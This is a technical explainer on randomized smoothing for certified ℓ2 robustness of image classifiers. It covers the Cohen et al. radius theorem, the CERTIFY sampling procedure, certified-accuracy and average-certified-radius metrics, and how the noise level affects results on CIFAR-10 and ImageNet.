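# Certified accuracy under randomized smoothing: adversarially trained and consistency-trained base models, and the choice of noise level

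## Smoothed classifiers and the certified radius

Randomized smoothing turns an ordinary trained network into an image classifier whose predictions provably stay the same when someone alters the image by less than a computed amount. It makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. A theorem then converts that class's share of the predictions into a distance within which no alteration can change the result. The theorem holds for any network, but the distance is large only if the network classifies noisy images well, which depends on its training.

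These alterations are called adversarial perturbations. An attacker can usually take a photograph that a network classifies correctly and compute a change to its pixels that makes the network misclassify it but is too small for a person to see. The standard method is projected gradient descent. At each step, the attacker finds the direction of pixel change that most increases the network's error, moves the pixels slightly in that direction, and brings the total change back within a permitted size if it exceeds it.

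Size here means the ℓ2 norm, or ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. Pixel values run from 0 to 1. On the usual scale of 255 brightness steps, an ℓ2 size of 1.0 is enough to move a single pixel through the whole scale, or to shift 100 pixels by about 25 steps each or 1,000 pixels by about 8 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). A radius of 1.0 therefore covers both a large change in one spot and a faint one spread over the whole picture.

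### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Most defenses against adversarial perturbations are supported by experiments in which attacks on the defended network fail. Such experiments don't rule out other attacks, and many of these defenses have later been broken. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven worked mainly by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. Attacks that got around this broke six of the seven completely and one partially. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis has shown to be ineffective.

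Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked images, held up in the 2018 examination, but the case for it is still empirical. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The runs ended at very similar error levels, so they conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better. This is good evidence about the perturbations that gradient search finds, but they granted that isolated, much worse ones might exist where gradient methods rarely find them.

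For each input, a certified defense either proves that no perturbation up to some size changes the prediction, or it abstains. Abstaining does not imply that an attack exists. Before smoothing, researchers mostly obtained such proofs by analyzing the network's internals, and Cohen and colleagues noted in 2019 that no exact method had scaled past networks of about 100,000 activations. Smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy inputs, so it can be applied to networks of any size.

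### The base classifier and the smoothed classifier

The method involves two classifiers. The base classifier, f, is the ordinary trained network. The smoothed classifier, g, returns the class that f predicts most often when Gaussian noise perturbs the input:

g(x) = the class c that maximizes P(f(x + ε) = c), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate (each color value of each pixel), and the noise is drawn independently for each coordinate. The top-class probability, p_A, is the probability that f returns its most frequent class under this noise, and p_B is the probability of the runner-up class. Any certificate applies to g, and it holds even if an attacker can fool f with a tiny perturbation of the same image.

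The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 32×32 color image has 3,072 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 0.5 × √3,072, or 28, while the certified radii at that noise level stay below 2. Random noise spreads over thousands of directions, and its standard deviation along any fixed direction is only σ. An attacker's perturbation lies entirely along one such direction, so certified radii are on the scale of σ rather than the length of the full noise vector.

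Nearly all measurements in this field use one of two image datasets, CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Krizhevsky, one of CIFAR-10's creators, describes it as 60,000 color images of 32×32 pixels in 10 classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. The version of ImageNet used for classification has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, and networks typically process the images at 224×224 pixels.

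The theorem is indifferent to how f came about, but the size of the certificate is not. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports that certified accuracy, roughly the share of test images that g gets provably right, degrades sharply when f has trained on clean images alone. Four ways of training f matter most here:

- Gaussian training adds Gaussian noise to the training images, usually at the σ that smoothing will later use. Cohen and colleagues trained their networks this way.
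- Standard adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, trains f on worst-case small perturbations found by attacking f itself, with no Gaussian noise.
- SmoothAdv, from Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, aims the attack at the smoothed classifier and trains f on the attacked images with the smoothing noise added.
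- Consistency training, from Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, is Gaussian training plus a penalty whenever f gives different predictions for different noisy copies of one image.

### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues proved that g returns the same class for every perturbation δ with ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

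Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution falls below z. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the mean. It maps 0.5 to 0, since half the draws fall below the mean. It maps 0.84 to about 1, 0.977 to about 2, and 0.99865 to 3. As the probability approaches 1, Φ⁻¹ goes to infinity, though very slowly.

In practice nearly everyone uses a simpler version. The runner-up cannot have more than what the top class leaves over, so p_B is at most 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) equals −Φ⁻¹(p_A), putting this worst value into the formula gives

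R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

With two classes the two formulas agree. With more classes the simple one can give a much smaller radius. Suppose σ = 0.5, the top class has 60% of the votes, the runner-up has 20%, and the rest are scattered. The full formula gives a radius of 0.27 and the simple one 0.13. If the top class has only 45%, the simple formula certifies nothing, even though that class is still well ahead of the others. Cohen and colleagues accepted the smaller radius because, in their experience, the votes outside the top class mostly go to a single other class, which makes 1 − p_A a fairly tight estimate of p_B.

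Lecuyer and colleagues derived the first guarantee for smoothing from differential privacy, a theory about protecting individual records in a database, and Li and colleagues later improved on it with information theory. Both guarantees came before that of Cohen and colleagues and gave smaller radii for the same votes. *Position* (2025) argues that certification does not yet amount to security, but it still ranks the worst-case analysis of Cohen and colleagues and its successors as the best-performing way to construct smoothing certificates.

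### Why the worst case is a straight line

The proof is short with two classes, and it also shows why nobody can improve the radius without knowing more about f.

For an image x and a perturbation δ, the smoothed classifier keeps its answer at x + δ if the base classifier f still returns the top class for more than half of the noisy copies of x + δ. The only known fact about f is that it returns the top class for noisy copies of x with probability p_A. The proof therefore finds the worst case among all base classifiers with the same p_A at x, which is the one that returns the top class least often for noisy copies of x + δ.

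The worst classifier assigns the top class a region that has probability p_A under the original noise distribution and as little probability as possible under the shifted one. This region consists of the points where the ratio of the shifted density to the original density is lowest. For two Gaussians of equal spread, the ratio at a point z is proportional to exp(δᵀz/σ²), so it depends only on how far z lies along the direction of δ and increases in that direction. The region is therefore a half-space extending in the direction opposite to δ. Its boundary is perpendicular to δ and lies at a distance σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x, which gives the region probability exactly p_A under the original distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about optimal statistical tests, shows that no other region satisfying this constraint has lower probability under the shifted distribution.

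Moving the cloud by δ brings its center closer to that boundary by the length of δ. The top class then keeps a share

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

of the votes. This exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which is the simple radius. To take numbers, let p_A = 0.9 and σ = 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.3 can cut the top class's share from 90% to 75% at the very worst, and one of length 0.64 can bring it down to an even split.

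With several classes, the designer places a second half-space on the opposite side and assigns it to the runner-up. Shifting the image then lowers the top class's share of the votes and raises the runner-up's. The full formula has the factor σ/2 because both shares move toward each other. Salman and colleagues prove the same guarantee by showing that Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance the image moves. If this value starts at 1.28 for the predicted class, the image must therefore move at least 1.28σ before the class loses its majority.

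The bound is tight because the worst-case classifier is a valid base classifier that produces the observed p_A, and a perturbation just longer than R flips its smoothed prediction. The vote shares alone cannot rule out this classifier, so they cannot certify a larger radius.

The radius R is what can be proved from the votes, and a particular network may be much more robust than that. For a linear two-class f, smoothing changes no predictions and R is exactly the distance to the decision boundary. At the other extreme, Cohen and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional f that returns the minority class on an interval around the input and the majority class everywhere else. Its smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, so its true radius is infinite, but the certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero. Moving the input can only make the noisy input less likely to land in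 the interval, but this cannot be inferred from the vote at a single point.

### From votes to a certificate

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. Their procedure, CERTIFY, has become the standard one, usually with the settings they chose:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class. This is the candidate.
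2. Run f on n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound on p_A that is wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If the bound exceeds one half, return the candidate and the radius σΦ⁻¹(lower bound). Otherwise abstain.

Luck probably added to the winning class's vote count in step 1, so using the same votes to estimate its share would overstate it. Step 2 therefore draws a fresh sample. A wrong pick in step 1 does little harm because the chosen class will normally get less than half the votes in step 2, and the procedure then abstains.

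Abstaining means refusing to answer when the vote is too close to support a claim, and evaluations count it as a failure. With these settings, the candidate needs about 50,490 of the 100,000 votes before the lower bound exceeds one half.

The lower bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934. It is the value of p_A at which a count at least as high as the observed one would occur with probability exactly α. For any smaller p_A, that probability would be below α. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on perceptual hashes (compact fingerprints for recognizing images), gives the bound for k votes out of n in a form convenient for calculation, as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1.

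If the candidate receives 90,000 of the 100,000 votes for an image at σ = 0.5, the observed share is 0.9 and the lower bound is 0.8970. Φ⁻¹(0.8970) is about 1.265, so the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.265, or 0.63. If the true p_A were known to be exactly 0.9, the radius would be 0.64, so using the lower bound reduces the radius very little here. The results for other vote counts at the same noise level are as follows.

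| Votes for the candidate, of 100,000 | Lower bound on p_A | Certified radius at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50,400 | 0.4991 | abstains |
| 60,000 | 0.5952 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.8970 | 0.63 |
| 99,900 | 0.99865 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The certified radius grows fastest when the top class's share of the votes is close to 100%. Raising that share from 60% to 90% adds about half a unit of radius, and the final 100 votes out of 100,000 add nearly as much. A base classifier that is usually right under noise therefore gets only a modest radius unless it is right on nearly every noisy sample.

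To predict a class without certifying a radius, Cohen and colleagues replace CERTIFY with a lighter procedure, PREDICT, which can run on as few as 100 noisy copies and abstains if the top two classes are too close. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies and on 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit these abstentions, because a perturbation slightly shorter than the certified radius cannot change what g returns but may push the vote so near to a tie that PREDICT abstains most of the time. The certificate protects only against a wrong class, so a system that cannot tolerate abstentions needs a certificate with a built-in margin.

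### The radius cap

The last row of the table is a ceiling. Suppose f returns the same class on every possible input, so that g is robust at any distance. CERTIFY will see 100,000 votes out of 100,000, and it still cannot conclude that p_A is 1, because a p_A slightly below 1 would often produce the same clean sweep. The chance of n unanimous votes is p_Aⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound α^(1/n), and hence the largest radius the procedure can ever return:

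R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

With α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, the lower bound is 0.99993 and the cap on the certified radius is about 3.81σ. The cap is 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.0. No model can certify a radius of 1.0 at σ = 0.25 under these settings.

More sampling raises the cap only slightly. Using a million copies instead of 100,000 would raise it from 3.81σ to 4.35σ, and reaching 5σ would take about 24 million. Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, attributes part of the problem to the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is more conservative than its stated error rate requires. A randomized version of the bound has exactly the stated error rate and gives larger radii, with the largest gains when f assigns nearly all copies to the same class. Raising σ increases the cap proportionally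 but makes the images harder for f to classify.

### What a certificate costs

Each certificate takes 100,000 runs of the network. On a 2018-era graphics card, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. At that speed, certifying the full CIFAR-10 test set takes about 42 hours. For ImageNet, they certified only 500 images.

Much of that sampling is unnecessary for deciding only whether an image is robust at one given radius. Voráček's procedure updates its confidence bounds as the votes arrive and stops once the answer is clear, with the same error guarantee. *RRISE* (2026) lists other ways to reduce computation, such as drawing fewer samples for easy images and reusing information across related classifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) cuts the certification step to a single run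 of the network, but its guarantee is weaker because it limits the average rate of false approvals over many inputs, whereas CERTIFY limits the chance of error on each one.

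## How certified accuracy at a radius is counted

A certificate covers a single image, so researchers compare classifiers by certifying many test images. Certified test accuracy at radius r is the fraction of the test set that g classifies correctly with a prediction that provably stays the same under every perturbation of ℓ2 norm up to r.

Since CERTIFY only estimates p_A, papers report what Cohen and colleagues call approximate certified accuracy, the fraction of test images for which CERTIFY returns the right class with a radius above r. An image fails if CERTIFY returns the wrong class, abstains, or returns the right class with too small a radius. Some definitions also count a radius exactly equal to r and others, such as the one in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026), do not, but the choice rarely changes the reported accuracy.

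The certified accuracy is called "approximate" because each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, so the count may wrongly include a few images. Cohen and colleagues derive a correction. If the approximate certified accuracy is 49% on 500 images, their formula gives a true certified accuracy of at least 48.0% with 99.9% confidence, and with 10,000 images the bound is 48.8%. They found the corrected and uncorrected curves almost indistinguishable and left the correction out of their main results.

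### Six images worked through

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the test set consists of six images whose p_A values are known exactly.

| Image | Most frequent class under noise | p_A | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship | ship | 0.99 | 1.16 |
| Truck | truck | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Horse | horse | 0.70 | 0.26 |
| Frog | frog | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Cat | dog | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Deer | deer | 0.45 | abstains |

At r = 0, the ship, truck, horse and frog count, so certified accuracy is 4/6, or 67%. The frog drops out at r = 0.25, leaving 50%. At r = 0.5 only the ship and truck remain (33%), and at r = 1.0 only the ship (17%).

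The cat image doesn't count at any radius because g classifies it as "dog", even though its certificate is valid and no perturbation smaller than 0.94 can change that answer. The deer image doesn't count at any radius either, although g classifies it correctly, because "deer" gets less than half the votes.

Cohen and colleagues describe certified accuracy at r = 0 as the standard accuracy of the smoothed classifier g. The deer example shows that it can be slightly lower, since g classifies five of the six images correctly but CERTIFY certifies only four. Neither figure is the clean accuracy of the base model f, which this procedure does not measure. A network can classify 95% of clean images correctly and still have a very low certified accuracy at r = 0 if it often misclassifies noisy images.

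Certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows, because an image that is robust at 0.5 is also robust at 0.25. It usually declines gradually and then drops to zero at the radius cap. The final drop comes from images on which all or nearly all of the votes agreed.

### A ceiling from noisy accuracy

An image counts at radius r only if the top class is correct and σΦ⁻¹(p_A) exceeds r. This means f must return the correct class on more than a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies. For r = 0.5, this threshold is 97.7% at σ = 0.25, 84.1% at σ = 0.5 and 69.1% at σ = 1.0. Jeong and Shin use the threshold to derive their training penalty, and *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it to study how certified accuracy falls when CERTIFY draws fewer samples.

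This limits how much any model can certify. Noisy accuracy, the accuracy of f on single noisy inputs, is the average over test images of the probability that f returns the correct class. Every image that counts at r contributes at least Φ(r/σ) to that average, and the other images contribute at least zero. Therefore

certified accuracy at r ≤ noisy accuracy / Φ(r/σ).

This is Markov's inequality, which bounds how often a non-negative quantity can exceed a threshold when its average is known. Apart from CERTIFY's small error rate, the bound holds however the base model was trained. If f classifies 30% of noisy images correctly at σ = 0.25, then g can certify at most 31% of images at r = 0.5.

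The bound is weakest at r = 0, where it allows certified accuracy to be twice the noisy accuracy. Voting can produce a gain of that size. If f is right on 51% of the noisy copies of every image, its noisy accuracy is 51%, but g classifies every image correctly.

High noisy accuracy, however, guarantees little at large radii. If f is right on exactly 90% of the noisy copies of every image at σ = 0.5, g certifies every image at r = 0.5 and none at r = 1.0. The bound is therefore only an upper limit on certified accuracy.

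### The 10% floor

A base classifier that returns "cat" for every input is right on 10% of the CIFAR-10 test set, which contains 1,000 images of each of ten classes. Noise never changes its answer, so its certified accuracy is 10% at every radius up to the cap, and a large enough σ extends this to any chosen radius.

If f instead picks a class at random for each noisy copy, it does not have this advantage, because every class gets about a tenth of the votes and CERTIFY abstains on every input. The 10% comes from giving the same answer every time, and trained networks can end up doing this too. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Jeong and Shin found that too strong a consistency penalty often produced a classifier with the maximum radius for every input and accuracy at chance level.

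A flat row of certified accuracies near 10% should raise suspicion. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* reports such figures for CIFAR-10 models trained without noise, with radii measured in the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute pixel changes). All of them lie between 7% and 13% from radius 0.5 to radius 3.0, which nearly constant classifiers would produce. One row rises from 9.2% to 10.6% as the radius grows, so its entries cannot all come from a single certification run of the same classifier.

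Low figures from working models are hard to interpret for the same reason. The Gaussian-trained model of Cohen and colleagues at σ = 0.5 certifies 8% of CIFAR-10 at r = 1.5, less than the 10% certified by a classifier that always returns "cat". To interpret a figure this low, one would need to know which classes the certified images belong to. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a constant classifier certifies only 0.1%, so 10% is an achievement.

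### Choices that change a comparison

Cohen and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 model for each of four noise levels. The last row below, the upper envelope, gives the best figure in each column.

| Certified accuracy (%) at r = | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | 83 | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.25 | 77 | 61 | 42 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| σ = 0.5 | 66 | 55 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 8 |
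| σ = 1.0 | 47 | 41 | 34 | 28 | 22 | 17 | 14 |
| Upper envelope | 83 | 61 | 43 | 32 | 22 | 17 | 14 |

No single classifier has all the accuracies in the last row. The envelope is useful for choosing the best model at a radius fixed in advance, but someone who has to deploy one model needs a single row. Comparing one method's envelope with another method's single row favors the envelope. Comparing single rows at different σ can be just as misleading. For example, at r = 1.0 the σ = 0.25 model scores zero simply because of the cap on its certified radius.

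The number of models behind an envelope also matters. Salman and colleagues trained hundreds of models and plotted CIFAR-10 results for the best of all models at each radius, the best for each σ, and one representative model per σ. Even at a fixed σ, the envelope can combine very different models. Jeong and Shin re-evaluated two of the SmoothAdv models at σ = 0.5. One certifies 64.4% at r = 0 and 21.8% at r = 1.5, and the other certifies 53.1% and 29.1%. An envelope over the two would show 64.4% and 29.1%.

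Most ImageNet results use 500 test images, so an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±4 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with ±1 point on the full CIFAR-10 test set. Testing two models on the same 500 images removes part of this error, but a one-point difference still amounts to five images.

Certifying only a small sample of test images has changed the ranking of two methods on CIFAR-10. In *MACER*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020) introduced a training method that maximizes an approximation of the certified radius. At σ = 0.25 and r = 0.5, they reported certified accuracy of 59% for their model and 57% for SmoothAdv. Jeong and Shin found that the MACER code certified only 500 consecutive test images by default. On all 10,000, certified accuracy was 55.8% for the MACER model and 57.0% for SmoothAdv.

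Network architecture also matters, and more for some training methods than others. At σ = 0.5 and r = 1.0, Jeong and Shin's Gaussian-trained model certified 22.0% of CIFAR-10 with either a 110-layer or a 20-layer residual network. With their consistency penalty at a fixed strength, the larger network certified 37.8% and the smaller one 35.6%. When Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with an earlier certified defense by Wong and colleagues, they ran smoothing with both a large network and the small architecture that the earlier defense used. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy than the earlier defense at every radius with the large network and at all but the smallest radii with the small one, so network size alone cannot explain the advantage.

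### Average certified radius

When two curves cross, neither model is better at every radius. Zhai and colleagues therefore introduced a single number, the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting an image as zero if the model misclassifies it or abstains. For the six images above, the ACR is (1.16 + 0.64 + 0.26 + 0.13)/6, or about 0.37.

ACR also equals the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. Each correctly classified image raises the curve by 1/6 from radius zero to its certified radius, so the area is the sum of these radii divided by six.

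ACR became the usual way to rank training methods. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from major conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten of these modified the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those based the claim on ACR alone and did not show higher certified accuracy at every radius. Sun and colleagues argue that the field should stop using ACR.

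Their theoretical objection begins with the constant classifier. On a problem with K classes, it can be right on at least 1/K of the images, always with a radius at the cap. Its ACR therefore grows with the cap, slowly but without limit, as the number of noise samples increases. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1.0, the constant classifier has an ACR of 0.38 with the usual 100,000 samples. With 24 million it would reach 0.5, still below the 0.534 that Sun and colleagues measured for Gaussian training with 100,000. The theorem exposes a flaw in the definition of ACR, but the constant classifier's ACR is too low to affect any published ranking on CIFAR-10.

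With two classes, the problem appears at realistic settings. Sun and colleagues compare two classifiers on a balanced two-class dataset at σ = 1. One is constant, and the other is right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image. With 50 noise samples per image, the constant classifier has the higher ACR, 0.565 against 0.544. Its ACR is lower with 100 samples, 0.750 against 0.756, but higher with 200, 0.913 against 0.909, and with any larger number. At 100,000 samples the constant classifier's ACR is about 1.90 and the other's is about 1.27, even though the other gets every image right and certifies all of them at r = 1.0, while the constant one is wrong on half the dataset.

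The objection that matters more in practice is that the radius grows fastest on easy images, where f is already right nearly every time. It grows there by more than 1,000σ per unit of p_A, compared with about 2.5σ near one half. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much to ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76. Among the six images above, raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 for the ship would add three times as much as raising it from 0.45 to 0.60 for the deer, even though only the deer would go from failing to passing. An increase that leaves p_A below one half adds nothing.

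### Whether training methods followed the metric

This bias matters because training methods can improve results on some images while worsening them on others. Sun and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10, methods with high ACR leave more images with p_A near 0, as well as more near 1, than Gaussian training does. The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 show this trade-off. CAT-RS is a 2023 method that applies different losses to easy and hard images, and the last row is a method that Sun and colleagues built to exploit the metric.

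| Training method | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 4.8% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 20.6% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 23.0% |

They also compared the average size of the gradient with respect to the network's parameters for easy images (p_A above one half) and hard images (p_A below one half). The ratio of easy to hard was 0.45 for Gaussian training, 0.78 for consistency training, 1.00 for SmoothAdv and 4.28 for CAT-RS. These ratios fit their argument only roughly, since consistency training has a higher ACR than SmoothAdv but a lower ratio.

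Their own method focuses Gaussian training on easy images. Partway through training, it discards the images that f mostly misclassifies under noise. From then on, it samples images with a larger approximate certified radius more often, and it replaces the sampled noise with noise of the same length that makes f fail, if it can find any. At σ = 1.0, it discarded 42% of the training set and still raised ACR to 0.844, compared with 0.815 for CAT-RS. At σ = 0.25 and 0.5, the two methods are practically tied.

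This experiment proves that a method can reach a top ACR while neglecting hard images, but not that earlier gains came only from neglect. Some of the figures complicate that explanation. At σ = 0.5, discarding hard images without the other two changes gave 68.4% accuracy at r = 0, almost the same as Gaussian training, and higher accuracy than Gaussian training at every larger radius. Most of the loss at r = 0 appeared when the search for harmful noise was added.

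The size of the loss also depends on the baseline. Sun and colleagues trained their Gaussian model on four noisy copies of each image per step, which raised its accuracy at r = 0 to 68.7%, from the 65.7% that Jeong and Shin reported for the original version. Against the weaker baseline, Jeong and Shin's milder consistency penalty costs less than one point at r = 0. At r = 0.5 and above, the newer methods certify clearly more images than either baseline. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this as real progress, but they worry about uses where the neglected images matter, such as a face recognition system with a high ACR that never learns certain faces.

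### What to report instead

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the upper envelope, which is the best certified accuracy across σ at each radius, for a fixed number of noise samples and a fixed error rate. This removes the excessive weight on easy images, because each image counts once at any radius. The 10% floor remains, since a constant classifier can still enter the envelope at large radii.

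When the number of samples varies, they recommend publishing the distribution of p_A, measured with many samples. Anyone can then work out certified accuracy at other settings without running the network again. For example, with 100 samples per image, an error rate of 1% and σ = 1.0, certifying r = 0.5 requires a p_A of about 0.81, compared with 0.69 if samples were unlimited. In the distribution for their own model, 31.6% of images reach 0.81, so that is the expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 samples, the same model certifies 36.5% of images.

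By this standard, one model beats another only if, at every threshold between 0.5 and 1, more of its images have p_A above the threshold, so many pairs have no winner. Gaussian training is the best of the tested methods for p_A between 0.5 and about 0.65 at every σ, so none of the others beats it. Because the curves cross, ranking the models by a single number requires weighting some radii more than others.

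Nobody appears to have published a rebuttal, and practice has only partly changed. *Robust Knowledge Graph Embedding via Denoising* (2025) still uses the average certified radius (ACR), along with ACR divided by σ. *RRISE* reports the distribution of certified radii alongside the average. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) uses ACR to mean certified accuracy at a given radius, but it selects one σ for each method by maximizing the area under the certified accuracy curve. For a classifier, that area is the average certified radius.

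## What the noise level controls

To certify a fixed radius r, f must classify a share Φ(r/σ) of the noisy copies correctly. Raising the noise level σ lowers this share but also makes every noisy copy harder to classify. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) describes the extreme case, in which very wide noise makes the smoothed classifier extremely robust, but only because it gives nearly the same answer for every image.

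For r = 0.5, the required share falls from 97.7% at σ = 0.25 to 69.1% at σ = 1.0. Doubling σ twice more lowers it only to 59.9% and then 55.0%, and it never falls below one half. The accuracy of f on noisy images can fall below one half, so at some point raising σ does more harm than good.

The pixel values in CIFAR-10 have a standard deviation of about 0.20 in each color channel, according to the figures Cohen and colleagues use to standardize their images. Noise at σ = 0.25 therefore varies more than the pixels do, and noise at σ = 1.0 has about five times their standard deviation.

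### The break-even point for one image

The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), and p_A depends on σ. If σ doubles and Φ⁻¹(p_A) halves, the radius stays the same. Suppose f classifies 99% of an image's noisy copies correctly at σ = 0.25, which gives a radius of 0.58. To keep that radius, f must classify 87.8% correctly at σ = 0.5 and 72.0% at σ = 1.0. At σ = 0.5, 95% would increase the radius to 0.82, and 80% would reduce it to 0.42. A larger σ therefore increases the radius only if p_A stays above the share needed to keep the radius constant.

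How fast p_A falls depends on the shape of the region that f assigns to the class. If the boundary is flat, p_A falls at exactly the break-even rate, so the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary at every σ.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (Mohapatra, Ko et al., 2021) analyzes regions that are bounded on all sides. For an image at the center of a ball-shaped region, the certified radius first grows with σ, then shrinks, and reaches zero when the typical noise vector is longer than the ball's radius. In high dimensions the drop is abrupt. With the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image and a ball of radius 28, the class gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.49, 79% at σ = 0.50 and 23% at σ = 0.51.

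Mohapatra and colleagues also calculate that if a class region lies entirely within the volume that the training images span, no point in it can be certified once σ exceeds about 0.71. Gaussian-trained networks do certify images at σ = 1.0, so their class regions must extend well beyond valid pixel values. This is plausible because the networks learn to classify noisy training images, which contain many pixel values below 0 and above 1.

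### Certified accuracy at three noise levels

The table gives the certified accuracy that Jeong and Shin measured for Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 models, with the required vote share in parentheses. For each model, training and smoothing use the same σ.

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% (50.0%) | 65.7% (50.0%) | 47.2% (50.0%) |
| 0.25 | 61.2% (84.1%) | 54.9% (69.1%) | 39.2% (59.9%) |
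| 0.5 | 42.2% (97.7%) | 42.8% (84.1%) | 34.0% (69.1%) |
| 0.75 | 25.1% (99.9%) | 32.5% (93.3%) | 27.8% (77.3%) |
| 1.0 | 0 (above the cap) | 22.0% (97.7%) | 21.6% (84.1%) |
| 1.5 | 0 (above the cap) | 8.3% (99.9%) | 14.0% (93.3%) |
| 2.0 | 0 (above the cap) | 0 (above the cap) | 10.0% (97.7%) |

Comparing cells with the same required share isolates how much noise harms classification. At σ = 0.25, 61.2% of images reach a share of 84.1%, compared with 42.8% at σ = 0.5 and 21.6% at σ = 1.0. For a share of 97.7%, the figures are 42.2%, 22.0% and 10.0%. Each doubling of σ thus reduces the number of images that meet the requirement by 30% to 55%.

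Whether the lower requirement makes up for this loss depends on the radius. Increasing σ from 0.25 to 0.5 lowers certified accuracy by six points at r = 0.25 but raises it by seven points at r = 0.75. The gain at r = 0.75 occurs because the smaller σ requires f to be right on 99.9% of the noisy copies, and few images meet that requirement.

In these results, doubling σ leaves certified accuracy nearly unchanged when the target radius is about twice the smaller σ. The models at σ = 0.25 and 0.5 are nearly tied at r = 0.5, and those at σ = 0.5 and 1.0 are nearly tied at r = 1.0. The σ = 0.12 model that Cohen and colleagues trained also fits this pattern, with 60% at r = 0.25 compared with 61% for the σ = 0.25 model.

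The pattern does not carry over to ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues obtained these certified accuracies:

| Radius | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 57% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 46% | 38% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 37% | 33% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 29% | 26% |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 19% |
| 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 12% |

On ImageNet, the σ = 0.5 model still has higher certified accuracy than the σ = 1.0 model at r = 1.5, three times the smaller σ. Its accuracy at that radius is half of what it is at r = 0, while the CIFAR-10 model with the same σ keeps only about an eighth. When the ImageNet network classifies an image correctly, it is more likely than the CIFAR-10 network to be right on nearly every noisy copy, so lowering the required share of correct copies adds fewer images. However, the three-point leads amount to only 15 of the 500 test images.

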